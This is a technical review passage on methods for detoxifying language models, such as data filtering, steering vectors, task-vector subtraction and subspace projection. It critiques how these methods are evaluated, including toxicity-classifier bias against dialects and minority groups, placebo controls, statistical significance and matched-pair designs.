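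For the 2021 paper *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, researchers at DeepMind trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text and tried several ways to detoxify it. They removed documents with high Perspective scores from the training data and used a second classifier to reject toxic outputs. Together, the two filters lowered the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.01.

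But the models trained on filtered text were worse at predicting text, especially text about and by minority groups. The original model predicted sentences about actresses and actors equally well, while the model trained on filtered text did worse on those about actresses. Among sentences about ethnic groups, performance fell most on those about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. The filter therefore created new biases as well as worsening old ones.

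Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern with four detoxification methods on GPT-2 medium. One of them, PPLM, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on the same tweets in White-Aligned English. With the strongest setting of another method, GeDi, this ratio rose to almost 400.

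Training on comments and testing on tweets caused part of the damage, but it doesn't readily explain the gap between the dialects, since both dialect sets were tweets. Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels that all four methods learned from. Annotators often misjudge dialects they don't know, and the names of minority groups are common in toxic comments because much abuse targets those groups. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews an experiment in which annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

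Newer classifiers still have this problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often and misses implicit hate. It scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. Language models make similar mistakes when used as classifiers. GLM wrongly flagged harmless statements about Black people more often than those about other groups, and *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) reports that GPT-4o flagged comments that people had judged harmless.

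There is less evidence about newer generators. Wang and colleagues' CausalDetox paper cites both 2021 studies but reports no test on dialect and no separate results for harmless text about minorities.

### How a classifier's mistakes can look like success

Suppose a model writes 1,000 texts. Forty are abusive, and a classifier flags 30 of them. Another 100 are harmless texts about gay people, and the classifier wrongly flags 30 of those. One detoxification method eliminates the 30 flagged abusive texts. Another makes the model stop mentioning gay people. Both reduce the number of flagged texts from 60 to 30, but the second removes no abuse.

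The DeepMind researchers asked people to rate their models' outputs. After strong detoxification, the raters found no toxicity in most of the texts that Perspective had scored as likely to be toxic. In the most heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs with a Perspective score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might therefore have removed more mentions of gay people but little abuse.

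A sound test needs an evaluator that was not used in the detoxification. Using a different classifier is not always enough, because two classifiers trained on similar labels can share the same biases. The DeepMind researchers filtered outputs with a BERT classifier so that they could grade them with Perspective, but they had trained BERT on Civil Comments, whose labels come from Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective.

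Human ratings are a better check if there are enough of them. Detoxified models produce so little toxic text that a random sample may contain hardly any. The DeepMind team therefore included extra texts with high toxicity scores and reweighted the ratings to compensate. Researchers need about 900 rated texts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% to 15% toxic outputs at the usual 5% significance level.

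Raw agreement between raters can also mislead. Wang and colleagues report 87% agreement on toxicity, but two raters who each called a random 20% of texts toxic would agree 68% of the time by chance.

### Did the meaning survive?

In the earlier CausalDetox example about marriage, toxicity fell because the content changed. Both outputs begin with the same 13 words, which say that women should submit to their husbands, but the steered output then calls this "an outdated notion".

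Toxicity and fluency scores would both improve. A similarity score might also miss the reversal in the writer's opinion, since the texts start alike and discuss the same subject. But a reader would give opposite answers for the two texts if asked whether the writer thinks wives should obey their husbands.

The rating instructions counted such reversals as successes. They listed the claim that women should obey their husbands as an example of toxic text, and a sentence much like the steered output as an example of non-toxic text. Even a polite wording of the original claim would probably have failed. A developer may well prefer a model that rejects the claim, but rejecting it changes the opinions the model expresses, and the paper should report that separately from a change in tone.

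To test whether only toxicity was removed, readers could record whether each output asserts, denies or omits the original claim, and whether it still mentions the same group. Once researchers have checked an automatic classifier against the readers' labels, it could label more texts. Pairing outputs is harder when a model writes freely, because two samples from the same model differ. Researchers can use the same random numbers for both outputs in a pair, as in the Gumbel method described earlier, or compare how often each claim and group appears across many outputs.

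Counting mentions of groups also catches a failure that perplexity can hide. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about women and accepts everything else. The probability of any particular text about a woman then falls by at most a factor of 100. Over a text of 100 tokens, this adds at most

ln(100)/100 = 0.046

to the average loss per token, which raises perplexity by less than 5%. The model has almost stopped writing about women, but its perplexity on text about them looks nearly normal. The DeepMind researchers prove the general version of this bound and conclude that a large gap in loss between groups reveals bias, but a small one does not rule it out. CFL's small gap is open to the same doubt.

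A test should include neutral prompts about different groups, and versions of the same prompts in different dialects. Readers can then judge whether the continuations stay on topic. When crowdworkers compared continuations this way for Xu and colleagues, they chose GeDi's half as often after prompts in African-American English as after prompts in White-Aligned English.

### Is a drop in arithmetic scores real?

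Tests of capability also need to go beyond perplexity and fluency. The heavily filtered DeepMind model's accuracy at predicting a passage's last word, measured by LAMBADA, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, even though human raters saw differences of at most 4% in the grammar, clarity and consistency of the detoxified models' text. The filtered model's activations had also become slightly less useful for recognising toxicity, an ability that moderation depends on.

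Even a suitable test gives noisy results. LLaMA-3-8B solved 51.4% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems before steering, 48.4% with 18 heads steered and 46.7% with 36. Wang and colleagues call the drop with 18 heads minimal, but toxicity on ToxiGen hardly fell at that setting, and their main toxicity result for this model uses 36 heads. A test should measure capability and toxicity with the same number of heads steered.

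GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, according to *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n problems as

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is about 1.38 percentage points here if Wang and colleagues used the whole test set. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(1.38² + 1.38²) = 1.95 points. The first drop is then about 1.5 standard errors and the second about 2.4. By the usual threshold of 1.96, only the second is statistically significant.

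But the runs are not independent, because the model attempted the same problems both times. A paired test counts only the problems that one run solved and the other missed. A drop of 3.0 points is about 40 problems. If the original model solved 120 problems that the steered one missed, and the steered one solved 80 that the original missed, the standard error is about √200, or 14 problems, so the drop is 2.8 standard errors. If the counts were 320 and 280, the overall scores would be the same, but the standard error would be about 24 problems and the drop only 1.6 standard errors.

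The CausalDetox paper doesn't give these counts. As a rough guide, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score.

| Heads steered | Accuracy | Drop in points | Standard errors, independent runs | Standard errors, paired (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 48.4% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
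| 36 | 46.7% | 4.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Other evidence in the paper also suggests the loss is real. Accuracy fell in all 24 combinations of model, number of heads and steering strength, and doubling the strength for LLaMA with 36 heads lowered it to 40.6%.

To show that arithmetic was unharmed, researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then show that the plausible range for the loss excludes anything larger. Failing to find a significant drop is not enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such limits in a test for changes in a model's dispositions. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model, where any difference must be noise. The earlier method it adapts also included known changes, to check that the test could detect them.

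With one answer per problem, GSM8K is too small to exclude a loss of 2 points. By the rule of thumb above, the 95% margin of error is 2.7 points even in a paired test. Averaging several answers to each problem would reduce this margin.

The 25 continuations of one prompt tend to have similar toxicity scores, so 1,000 prompts do not provide 25,000 independent results. If the correlation between scores for the same prompt is 0.3, the true standard error is √(1 + 24 × 0.3) ≈ 2.9 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Miller recommends clustering standard errors by group in such cases.

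### Placebo edits

Any large enough disturbance can change a model's toxicity score, even if it only makes the output incoherent. Researchers can check for this by making meaningless changes of the same size, such as steering random heads or adding random vectors to the chosen heads.

In the local steering experiment by Wang and colleagues, steering random heads raised perplexity to 14.9 and steering PNS heads raised it to 14.8, but only steering the PNS heads reduced toxicity much. This is good evidence that general damage did not cause the reduction. But a single random set could be unusual. With 19 random sets, the chosen heads would outperform all of them by luck only one time in 20.

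Two vectors added at the same nominal strength can differ in size, because CausalDetox also scales each one by the head's own activations. A fair placebo would match the length of the vector actually added. A better one would match its average effect on next-token probabilities in neutral text, because many random directions may have little effect on the output. A vector for an unrelated trait, such as formality, would be a stricter control.

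The placebo should also go through the capability tests. If intervening on random heads lowers LLaMA's arithmetic accuracy as much as intervening on PNS heads does, then choosing heads causally has not protected its arithmetic.

### Comparing methods at equal toxicity

A method can usually reduce toxicity further by intervening more strongly, but with more loss of capability. When researchers test each method at only one setting, the results may therefore reflect differences in intervention strength rather than in the methods. With Vicuna on ToxiGen, steering probe-selected heads gave a toxicity score of 0.164 and a perplexity of 12.3, while steering PNS-selected heads gave 0.139 and 13.1. Stronger steering of the probe-selected heads might or might not have reached 0.139 at a perplexity below 13.1.

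The PNS results for LLaMA-3-8B on Implicit Hate illustrate how much the setting matters. A language model graded fluency from 0 to 2.

| Heads | Strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.299 | 16.4 | 1.40 |
| 18 | 5 | 0.263 | 13.3 | 1.44 |
| 18 | 10 | 0.196 | 36.1 | 0.77 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.214 | 17.0 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.124 | 38.5 | 0.57 |
| 72 | 5 | 0.145 | 17.2 | 1.22 |
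| 72 | 10 | 0.099 | 78.0 | 0.31 |

Steering 72 heads at strength 5 halves toxicity, to about 0.15, with little loss of fluency. Steering 36 heads would need a strength between 5 and 10 to reach the same level, and steering 18 heads does not reach it even at strength 10. Comparing 72 heads at strength 10 with 18 heads at strength 5 would wrongly suggest that using more heads ruins the model.

Researchers should vary the strength of every method and plot toxicity against each kind of capability loss. If one method loses less at every level of toxicity, it is better on that measure. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much toxicity a developer will accept. To compare methods at a single level, researchers should choose the strengths using prompts that are not in the test, because picking the best result on the test prompts favours whichever method had more settings to try.

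### Comparing new results with Perspective scores

Most older results use Perspective, which is scheduled to shut down after December 2026, according to Jigsaw's notice. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no help with moving to another tool.

The unannounced retraining described at the start had already made older scores hard to compare. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of 37 models from HELM, a public benchmark, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place for toxicity. They also rescored published detoxification results, and the expected maximum toxicity of one method, UDDIA, fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, although its texts were the same. Most rival methods' scores changed by different amounts, so UDDIA's relative standing changed too.

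Rescoring only the continuations creates another error. The newer version of Perspective no longer classifies many of the prompts as toxic, so a group of "toxic prompts" chosen by the old scores includes milder ones. Models then appear less toxic than they would if the same version scored both the prompts and the continuations.

Anyone with saved outputs can rescore them with Perspective until the service closes, and should record the date of scoring. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check how closely a replacement classifier agrees with Perspective, but the archive won't have scores for text written by new models. To compare a new method with an old one after the closure, researchers will need to use the old method's saved outputs or run it again, then score both sets of texts with the same version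 of another classifier.

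## How do the causal methods compare with vector arithmetic?

Vector arithmetic changes a model by adding or subtracting a fixed set of numbers, and it doesn't use a causal graph. Its published reductions in toxicity are similar in size to those of the causal methods, but few experiments compare the two directly. The approaches overlap when a steering vector is computed from well-matched toxic and civil texts, because that vector is itself an estimate of a causal effect. If the texts are unmatched, the vector also includes everything else that distinguishes the two sets.

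### Subtracting weights

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, make a model less toxic by first making a copy of it more toxic:

1. Fine-tune the copy on toxic text, which changes its weights from θ to θ′.
2. Compute the task vector τ = θ′ − θ.
3. Give the original model the weights θ − λτ, choosing the strength λ on separate validation data.

They did this to GPT-2 Large with comments that had a toxicity score above 0.8, then scored 1,000 outputs of each model with Detoxify.

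| Model | Toxic outputs | Average toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on civil comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | 0.45 | over 10¹⁰ |

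The random vector, used as a control, changed nothing, so the direction of the task vector matters. The last model produced no toxic outputs only because it could no longer produce language. Subtraction also led to fewer toxic outputs than fine-tuning on civil comments (8 against 18), but the difference is about two standard errors.

The toxic comments also differ from GPT-2's original training text in being short, opinionated and mostly about the news. The task vector includes the effect of learning these traits, so subtracting it pushes the model away from them as well as from toxicity. One remedy would be to fine-tune a second copy of the model on civil versions of the same comments and subtract only the difference between the two task vectors. If the effects of fine-tuning are additive, the effects of everything the two sets of comments share cancel out. Ilharco and colleagues combine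 task vectors in a similar way to transfer sentiment classification from Amazon reviews to Yelp reviews, but for toxicity they subtract a single vector.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, work out when such an edit does not affect other tasks. A small weight change τ changes the output on an input x by approximately τ · J(x), where J(x) measures how sensitive the output is to each weight. Subtracting a toxic task vector therefore leaves arithmetic unaffected only if τ · J(x) is close to zero for every arithmetic problem x. They prove that this holds if the two tasks rely on entirely separate features within each layer, but acknowledge that real models rarely satisfy this condition. It is especially unlikely to hold for toxicity, since writing insults and solving word problems both rely on grammar.

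### What a difference of means contains

Steering vectors have a similar weakness, which the 2,000 comments from earlier can illustrate. Suppose that toxicity and topic have separate effects on a model's activations at some layer, and that these effects add:

activation = h₀ + T·t + S·g + noise.

Here T is 1 for a toxic comment and 0 otherwise, S is 1 for a political comment and 0 otherwise, and t and g are the vectors by which toxicity and politics shift the activations. Since 80% of the toxic comments and 30% of the others are political, the means are

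- toxic comments: h₀ + t + 0.8g;
- non-toxic comments: h₀ + 0.3g.

The difference is t + 0.5g. A researcher who subtracts it to remove toxicity also removes half the effect of politics. The table leaves out h₀ and the noise.

| Comment | Before | After subtracting t + 0.5g | After subtracting t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, political | t + g | 0.5g | g |
| Toxic, other | t | −0.5g | 0 |
| Civil, political | g | −t + 0.5g | −t + g |
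| Civil, other | 0 | −t − 0.5g | −t |

On average, the edit moves the toxic comments to h₀ + 0.3g, exactly where the non-toxic ones started. It gives them the topics of civil comments as well as the tone, causing the same loss of content as filtering. Any constant vector, even a perfect one, also moves civil text, as the last two rows show.

With more features, the difference of means is t plus, for each other feature, its effect multiplied by the difference in how common it is between the two sets. Matched pairs make these differences in frequency zero without changing the arithmetic. If every toxic comment has a civil version on the same topic, politics is equally common in both sets and g cancels. The difference of means is then the average treatment effect of toxicity on the activations.

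If the topic is recorded, we can do without pairs by computing the difference among political comments and among the others, then averaging the two. Pairs also balance unrecorded features, but any change that the rewriter makes consistently stays in the vector.

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a model with a vector that targets one concept may also change related features of the text it writes, so a comparison of steered and unsteered texts can mix several effects. Controlling for the whole text would violate positivity, because the text reveals the value of the target concept.

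### Steering with unbalanced examples

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests the topic problem on ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. The experimenters sorted examples into five topic groups and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from one group. With the skewed set, one mean-based vector's score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Its cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849, so it had become mostly a topic vector.

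Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which means the skewed examples still contained enough information about the concept. The paper's own method, which does not need topic labels, scored 0.543. Removing a topic direction is a reasonable repair when pairs are unavailable, but if the topic direction g and the toxicity direction t are not at right angles in the model, projecting out g also removes part of t.

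The same thing can happen with features other than topic. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines models that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their errors fall almost entirely on one kind of example, so a vector computed from the difference between successes and failures mainly captures a preference for one answer. Steering with that vector changes which answer the model favours without improving its reasoning. According to *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an "age" vector in an image generator also changes a person's gender when it is computed from mostly male examples of old people.

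Placebo tests do not detect this kind of mixing. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), mean-difference vectors moved the targeted behaviours by 0.124 on average over 109 settings. Three kinds of control vector had almost no effect: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed after shuffling the labels, and vectors chosen to disturb unrelated text equally. This is good evidence that steering does more than cause general damage. But t + 0.5g would pass all three tests. Shuffling the labels spreads the political comments evenly between the two sets, so the shuffled vector contains neither t nor g. To detect the unwanted 0.5g, a researcher has to measure how steering affects the topic.

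Yi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models*, obtain a partial match without collecting any pairs. They have the model write several continuations of a prompt and classify which ones are toxic. They then place a toxic continuation in front of the prompt in one run and the least toxic one in another, and compare the attention outputs. Both runs use the same prompt, so its topic largely cancels out, though the two continuations may still differ in content.

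They repeat this for several kinds of toxicity, merge the vectors, and subtract the merged vector as the model generates text. For GPT-2 Large, the toxicity probability after toxic prompts fell from 85.8% to 51.9%, but the perplexity of the output rose from 13.0 to 22.9. Further training on non-toxic text did slightly worse on both measures, at 55.7% and 24.5.

### Concepts that can vary freely

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give conditions under which adding a vector changes one concept and nothing else. They call two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values gives a well-defined output. Language and gender are separable because each combination has a word, as with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", but "English or French" and "English or Russian" are not, because no word can be both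 French and Russian.

They define a concept's direction using pairs of contexts that change the odds of that concept but not those of any separable concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They prove that adding this direction makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". A classifier trained on ordinary text comes with no such guarantee. If French texts were mostly about men, a classifier for French would learn to use maleness as a clue.

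Tone and topic are separable in this sense because people can be rude or civil about either politics or gardening. Park and colleagues point out that separable concepts can still be correlated, as tone and topic can be in a collection of comments. Tone and claim are not separable when the claim is the insult, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover that case.

The theorem also covers less than detoxification requires. It applies only to the model's final vector, which the model converts linearly into next-word scores, and to concepts that a reader can identify from a single word. Detoxifiers usually steer earlier layers, and a text can become abusive over many words. The theorem also doesn't provide the pairs. Park and colleagues find suitable pairs of prompts difficult to construct, so they start from pairs of words and derive the steering direction using a geometry in which separable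 concepts lie at right angles.

This geometry reportedly fits LLaMA-2, but the post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. If so, finding toxicity at right angles to a topic would be weak evidence that a model represents them separately.

### Subtracting only the unique part

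Without matched data, a researcher can try to clean a task vector by comparing it with others. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025), a toxic task vector has a part that it shares with task vectors for harmless tasks and a part unique to it. The procedure for two vectors is as follows:

1. In each layer, find the directions in which each task vector changes the output.
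2. Project onto the directions of one vector and then onto those of the other. A direction common to both survives almost unchanged, while one that belongs to only one of them shrinks.
3. Treat a direction as shared if it keeps more than 85% of its length.
4. Remove the shared directions from the toxic task vector, and subtract what remains from the model's weights.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on toxic examples, then removed the directions that the resulting model shared with models trained on physics problems, Roman history, clinical notes, instructions and conversations. The table shows the results on ToxiGen alongside those of Model Surgery, an earlier method that uses a linear probe to choose which weights to edit.

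| Measure | Original | Whole vector subtracted | Unique part subtracted | Model Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on ToxiGen | 79.1 | 73.1 | 32.1 | 39.9 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 | 14.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.0 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 37.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 41.7 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 41.7 |
| TydiQA (questions in several languages) | 48.1 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Average of the four tests | 35.9 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 34.9 |

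Subtracting the whole vector barely reduced toxicity on ToxiGen and clearly damaged reasoning and knowledge. Subtracting only the unique part reduced toxicity far more and did less damage. Damirchi and colleagues describe the reduction as 47%, but it is 47 points, or 59% in relative terms. Subtracting the whole vector worked much better on RealToxicityPrompts than on ToxiGen, lowering the score from 51.4 to 17.3, but subtracting the unique part lowered it to 5.9 and Model Surgery lowered it to 5.2.

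The steady arithmetic scores mean little, because a model that solves only one problem in seven has little accuracy to lose. The toxic task vectors also came from the same two datasets as the tests, so part of the gain may be specific to the style of those datasets.

"Unique" means unique within the chosen pool of vectors. As the researchers subtracted more, performance on the other tasks fell fastest with a pool of only two chat models and held up best with the full pool. A larger pool protects more abilities, but only those its members have learned. ToxiGen is largely about minority groups, unlike physics problems or Roman history. The directions for writing about those groups could therefore count as unique to toxicity, and none of the four tests would detect their loss.

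The method can also make the opposite error. Two models in the pool are "uncensored" chat models. If they share directions with the toxic model because they write abuse more readily, the method classifies those directions as shared and leaves them in place. Matched toxic and civil training texts would address both problems more directly, because the contrast would come from the texts instead of from whichever models were available.

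### Projecting out a toxic subspace

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do use pairs. Their method, ProFS, removes several directions at once:

1. Run toxic and civil texts through the model and subtract the activations of each civil text from those of its toxic partner.
2. Remove from these differences the direction of the average civil activation, which mostly encodes common words.
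3. Find the k directions in which the differences are largest overall.
4. Edit the upper layers so that their feed-forward blocks can no longer write anything in those directions.

Step 2 is essential. Without it, GPT-2 medium's toxicity fell to 9.9%, but its perplexity rose from 29.7 to 94.9 and it wrote nonsense.

They justify the method with a model in which a toxic text's activation is the sum of components for common words, toxicity, context and noise, and its civil partner's activation lacks the toxicity component. The context component is identical in both, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels it, just as it cancels g in matched pairs.

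Their actual pairs do not match this description well. They come from the set that Lee and colleagues built by steering GPT-2, and the two texts in each pair share only an opening. In one pair, both texts begin "National netball associations have". The civil text goes on to describe investigations following a scandal, while the "toxic" one describes a cancelled tournament and contains no abuse.

Step 3 does not average the differences between pairs, so random differences in content do not cancel out. Suppose that half of the pairs differ by t + g and the other half by t − g. The average is t, but the differences vary along both t and g, so removing the two largest directions also removes g, the topic. In GPT-2, the first two directions correspond to swearwords and insults. The third and fourth correspond to words such as "disclaimer" and "globalization", so some content survived the subtraction.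 ProFS removes only the first two directions from GPT-2, but it removes ten from the larger models, where the risk of removing content is greater.

For the same reason, ProFS does not need labels showing which text in a pair is toxic. Swapping the labels in half of the pairs barely changed the toxicity of the edited GPT-2, which was 28.2%. With the same swap, DPO, which depends on the labels, left the model more toxic than the original. This makes ProFS robust to labelling mistakes, but it also shows that it removes whatever differs most within the pairs.

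These are the results for GPT-2 medium:

| Method | Pairs | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| ProFS | 50 | 30.6% | 31.4 |
| ProFS | 500 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| ProFS, middle layers only | 500 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| DPO | 500 | 37.6% | 29.8 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 36.4% | 29.9 |

ProFS needs far less data than DPO and is faster, taking 16 seconds with 500 pairs compared with 187 seconds for DPO. It removes more toxicity but raises perplexity more. The comparison may understate what DPO can do, since DPO more than halved toxicity when Lee and colleagues trained it on the full set of pairs. In four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, ProFS changed the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than 0.7 points.

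Uppaal and colleagues also asked an edited model about the history of a swearword, and it answered. This is the right kind of test of whether editing removes content, but a handful of examples is too few to show how often content survives.

### Adding toxic text to pretraining

How well steering works also depends on what the model was trained on. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on more toxic text makes it represent toxicity more distinctly. They trained versions of Olmo-1B from scratch on the same clean web text plus different amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0% to 25% of the total.

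The idea came from a tiny transformer that had to store 12 features in 4 dimensions, so some overlapped. When one feature was rare in training, its direction overlapped heavily with another feature's. The overlap shrank as the feature became more common.

In Olmo, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each attention head to recognise toxic sentences. Average accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more heads had high accuracy. This small change is indirect evidence of separation, because a head can predict toxicity well while also encoding the topic.

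Steering provides a better test. Thirty heads were steered at three strengths, and Perspective scored the outputs from 0 to 100. Perplexity here is converted from the reported loss on ordinary web text.

| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 15.2 |
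| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 25.3 |

Training on 4chan data made the unsteered model more toxic, but steering then worked much better. On ToxiGen, weak steering of this model gave a lower toxicity score than strong steering of the model trained without 4chan data, with a perplexity of 14.2 instead of 17.8. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage disappeared at higher steering strengths, where both models scored about 14 at a perplexity between 17 and 18.

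The researchers chose the 10% model because it had the lowest toxicity after steering in these tests, so its results probably look slightly better than they should. With more than 10% 4chan text, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

DPO shows the same benefit as vector arithmetic, lowering the ToxiGen score to 38.9 in the clean model and to 27.5 in the 10% model. A developer who removes all toxic text before pretraining may therefore make later detoxification harder, whichever method they use. The models are small, so the best proportion of toxic text for a large one could be quite different.

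### Which comparisons are head to head?

The next table lists the arithmetic methods first, then the causal ones. The numbers in each row come from the same experiment, but different rows use different prompts, classifiers and definitions of toxicity, so they cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Model | Toxicity | Capability | Comparator | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a task vector (Ilharco and colleagues) | GPT-2 Large | 4.8% → 0.8% | Perplexity 16.4 → 16.9 | Fine-tuning on civil comments: 1.8%, perplexity 17.2 | Toxic comments |
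| Subtracting its unique part (Damirchi and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-7B | 79.1 → 32.1 | Four-test average 35.9 → 34.2 | Whole vector: 73.1, average 31.5 | Toxic text and other fine-tuned models |
| Projecting out a subspace (Uppaal and colleagues) | GPT-2 medium | 48.0% → 26.8% | Perplexity 29.7 → 32.5 | DPO on 500 pairs: 37.6%, perplexity 29.8 | 500 pairs |
| Prompt-specific vectors (Yi and colleagues) | GPT-2 Large | 85.8% → 51.9% | Output perplexity 13.0 → 22.9 | Training on civil text: 55.7%, perplexity 24.5 | None beyond the prompt |
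| Weak steering after 10% toxic pretraining (Li and colleagues) | Olmo-1B | 49.5 → 16.3 | Perplexity 13.7 → 14.2 | Same steering, clean pretraining: 36.3, perplexity 13.9 | Toxic pretraining text and toxicity labels |
| Steering causally selected heads (Wang and colleagues) | LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | GSM8K 51.4% → 46.7% | Probe-selected heads: 0.208, GSM8K not reported | Pairs |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten text (Shao and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-7B | 0.59 → 0.16 | MMLU 40.9% → 38.6% | UniDetox: 0.28 | 640 rewrites |
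| Word-level penalties (CFL, Madhavan and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.179 → 0.108 | Some rise in perplexity | None on the same prompts | Comments and a toxicity classifier |
| Switching off 15 heads (Pettyjohn and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B | 16.7% lower | Perplexity 9.66 → 9.88 | Random heads: about 5% higher toxicity | Toxic prompts and trained lenses |

In CausalDetox, Wang and colleagues compare a causal method with ordinary steering. Both use the same vector arithmetic and differ only in how they choose the attention heads to steer. The comparison therefore tests where to apply a steering vector, not whether causal methods do better than vector arithmetic.

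The comparison of ProFS with DPO is a more direct test, because ProFS does arithmetic on pairs and DPO trains on the same kind of pairs. ProFS did clearly better when pairs were scarce. But the pairs were poor counterfactuals, and the two methods ended at different levels of toxicity, so the result does not show which one preserves more capability.

Li and colleagues compare steering with another way of changing the training data. Two of their baselines are pretrained with a toxicity label on each text and later asked for non-toxic text. At about the same perplexity, they were less toxic than the clean model with medium steering on ToxiGen (22.0 and 19.0, against 28.3) but more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (28.3 and 30.1, against 20.4). Labelling does not rewrite the texts, and a model trained this way can still learn that some topics tend to be toxic.

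In LLaMA-2-7B, subtracting the unique part of a task vector lowered toxicity by 59% and MMLU accuracy by 2.2 points, while fine-tuning on rewritten text lowered toxicity by 73% and MMLU accuracy by 2.3 points. These results come from different papers that both used ToxiGen but measured toxicity differently, so the comparison is rough and neither approach has an obvious advantage.

Invariance training cannot be compared with vector arithmetic, even roughly. The arithmetic experiments in the table use fine-tuning, preference training, decoding methods and other edits as baselines, but none includes a penalty for counterfactual invariance. The main experiments with such penalties did not measure how much toxic text a model writes.

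The most informative experiment would keep the arithmetic and the heads fixed and change only the data. A researcher could compute one steering vector from ordinary toxic and civil comments and another from matched pairs, then adjust their strengths until the model's outputs were equally toxic. The researcher would then count how often the model still wrote about each topic and group. If the derivation above is right, only the first vector should make the model avoid topics that are common in toxic comments.
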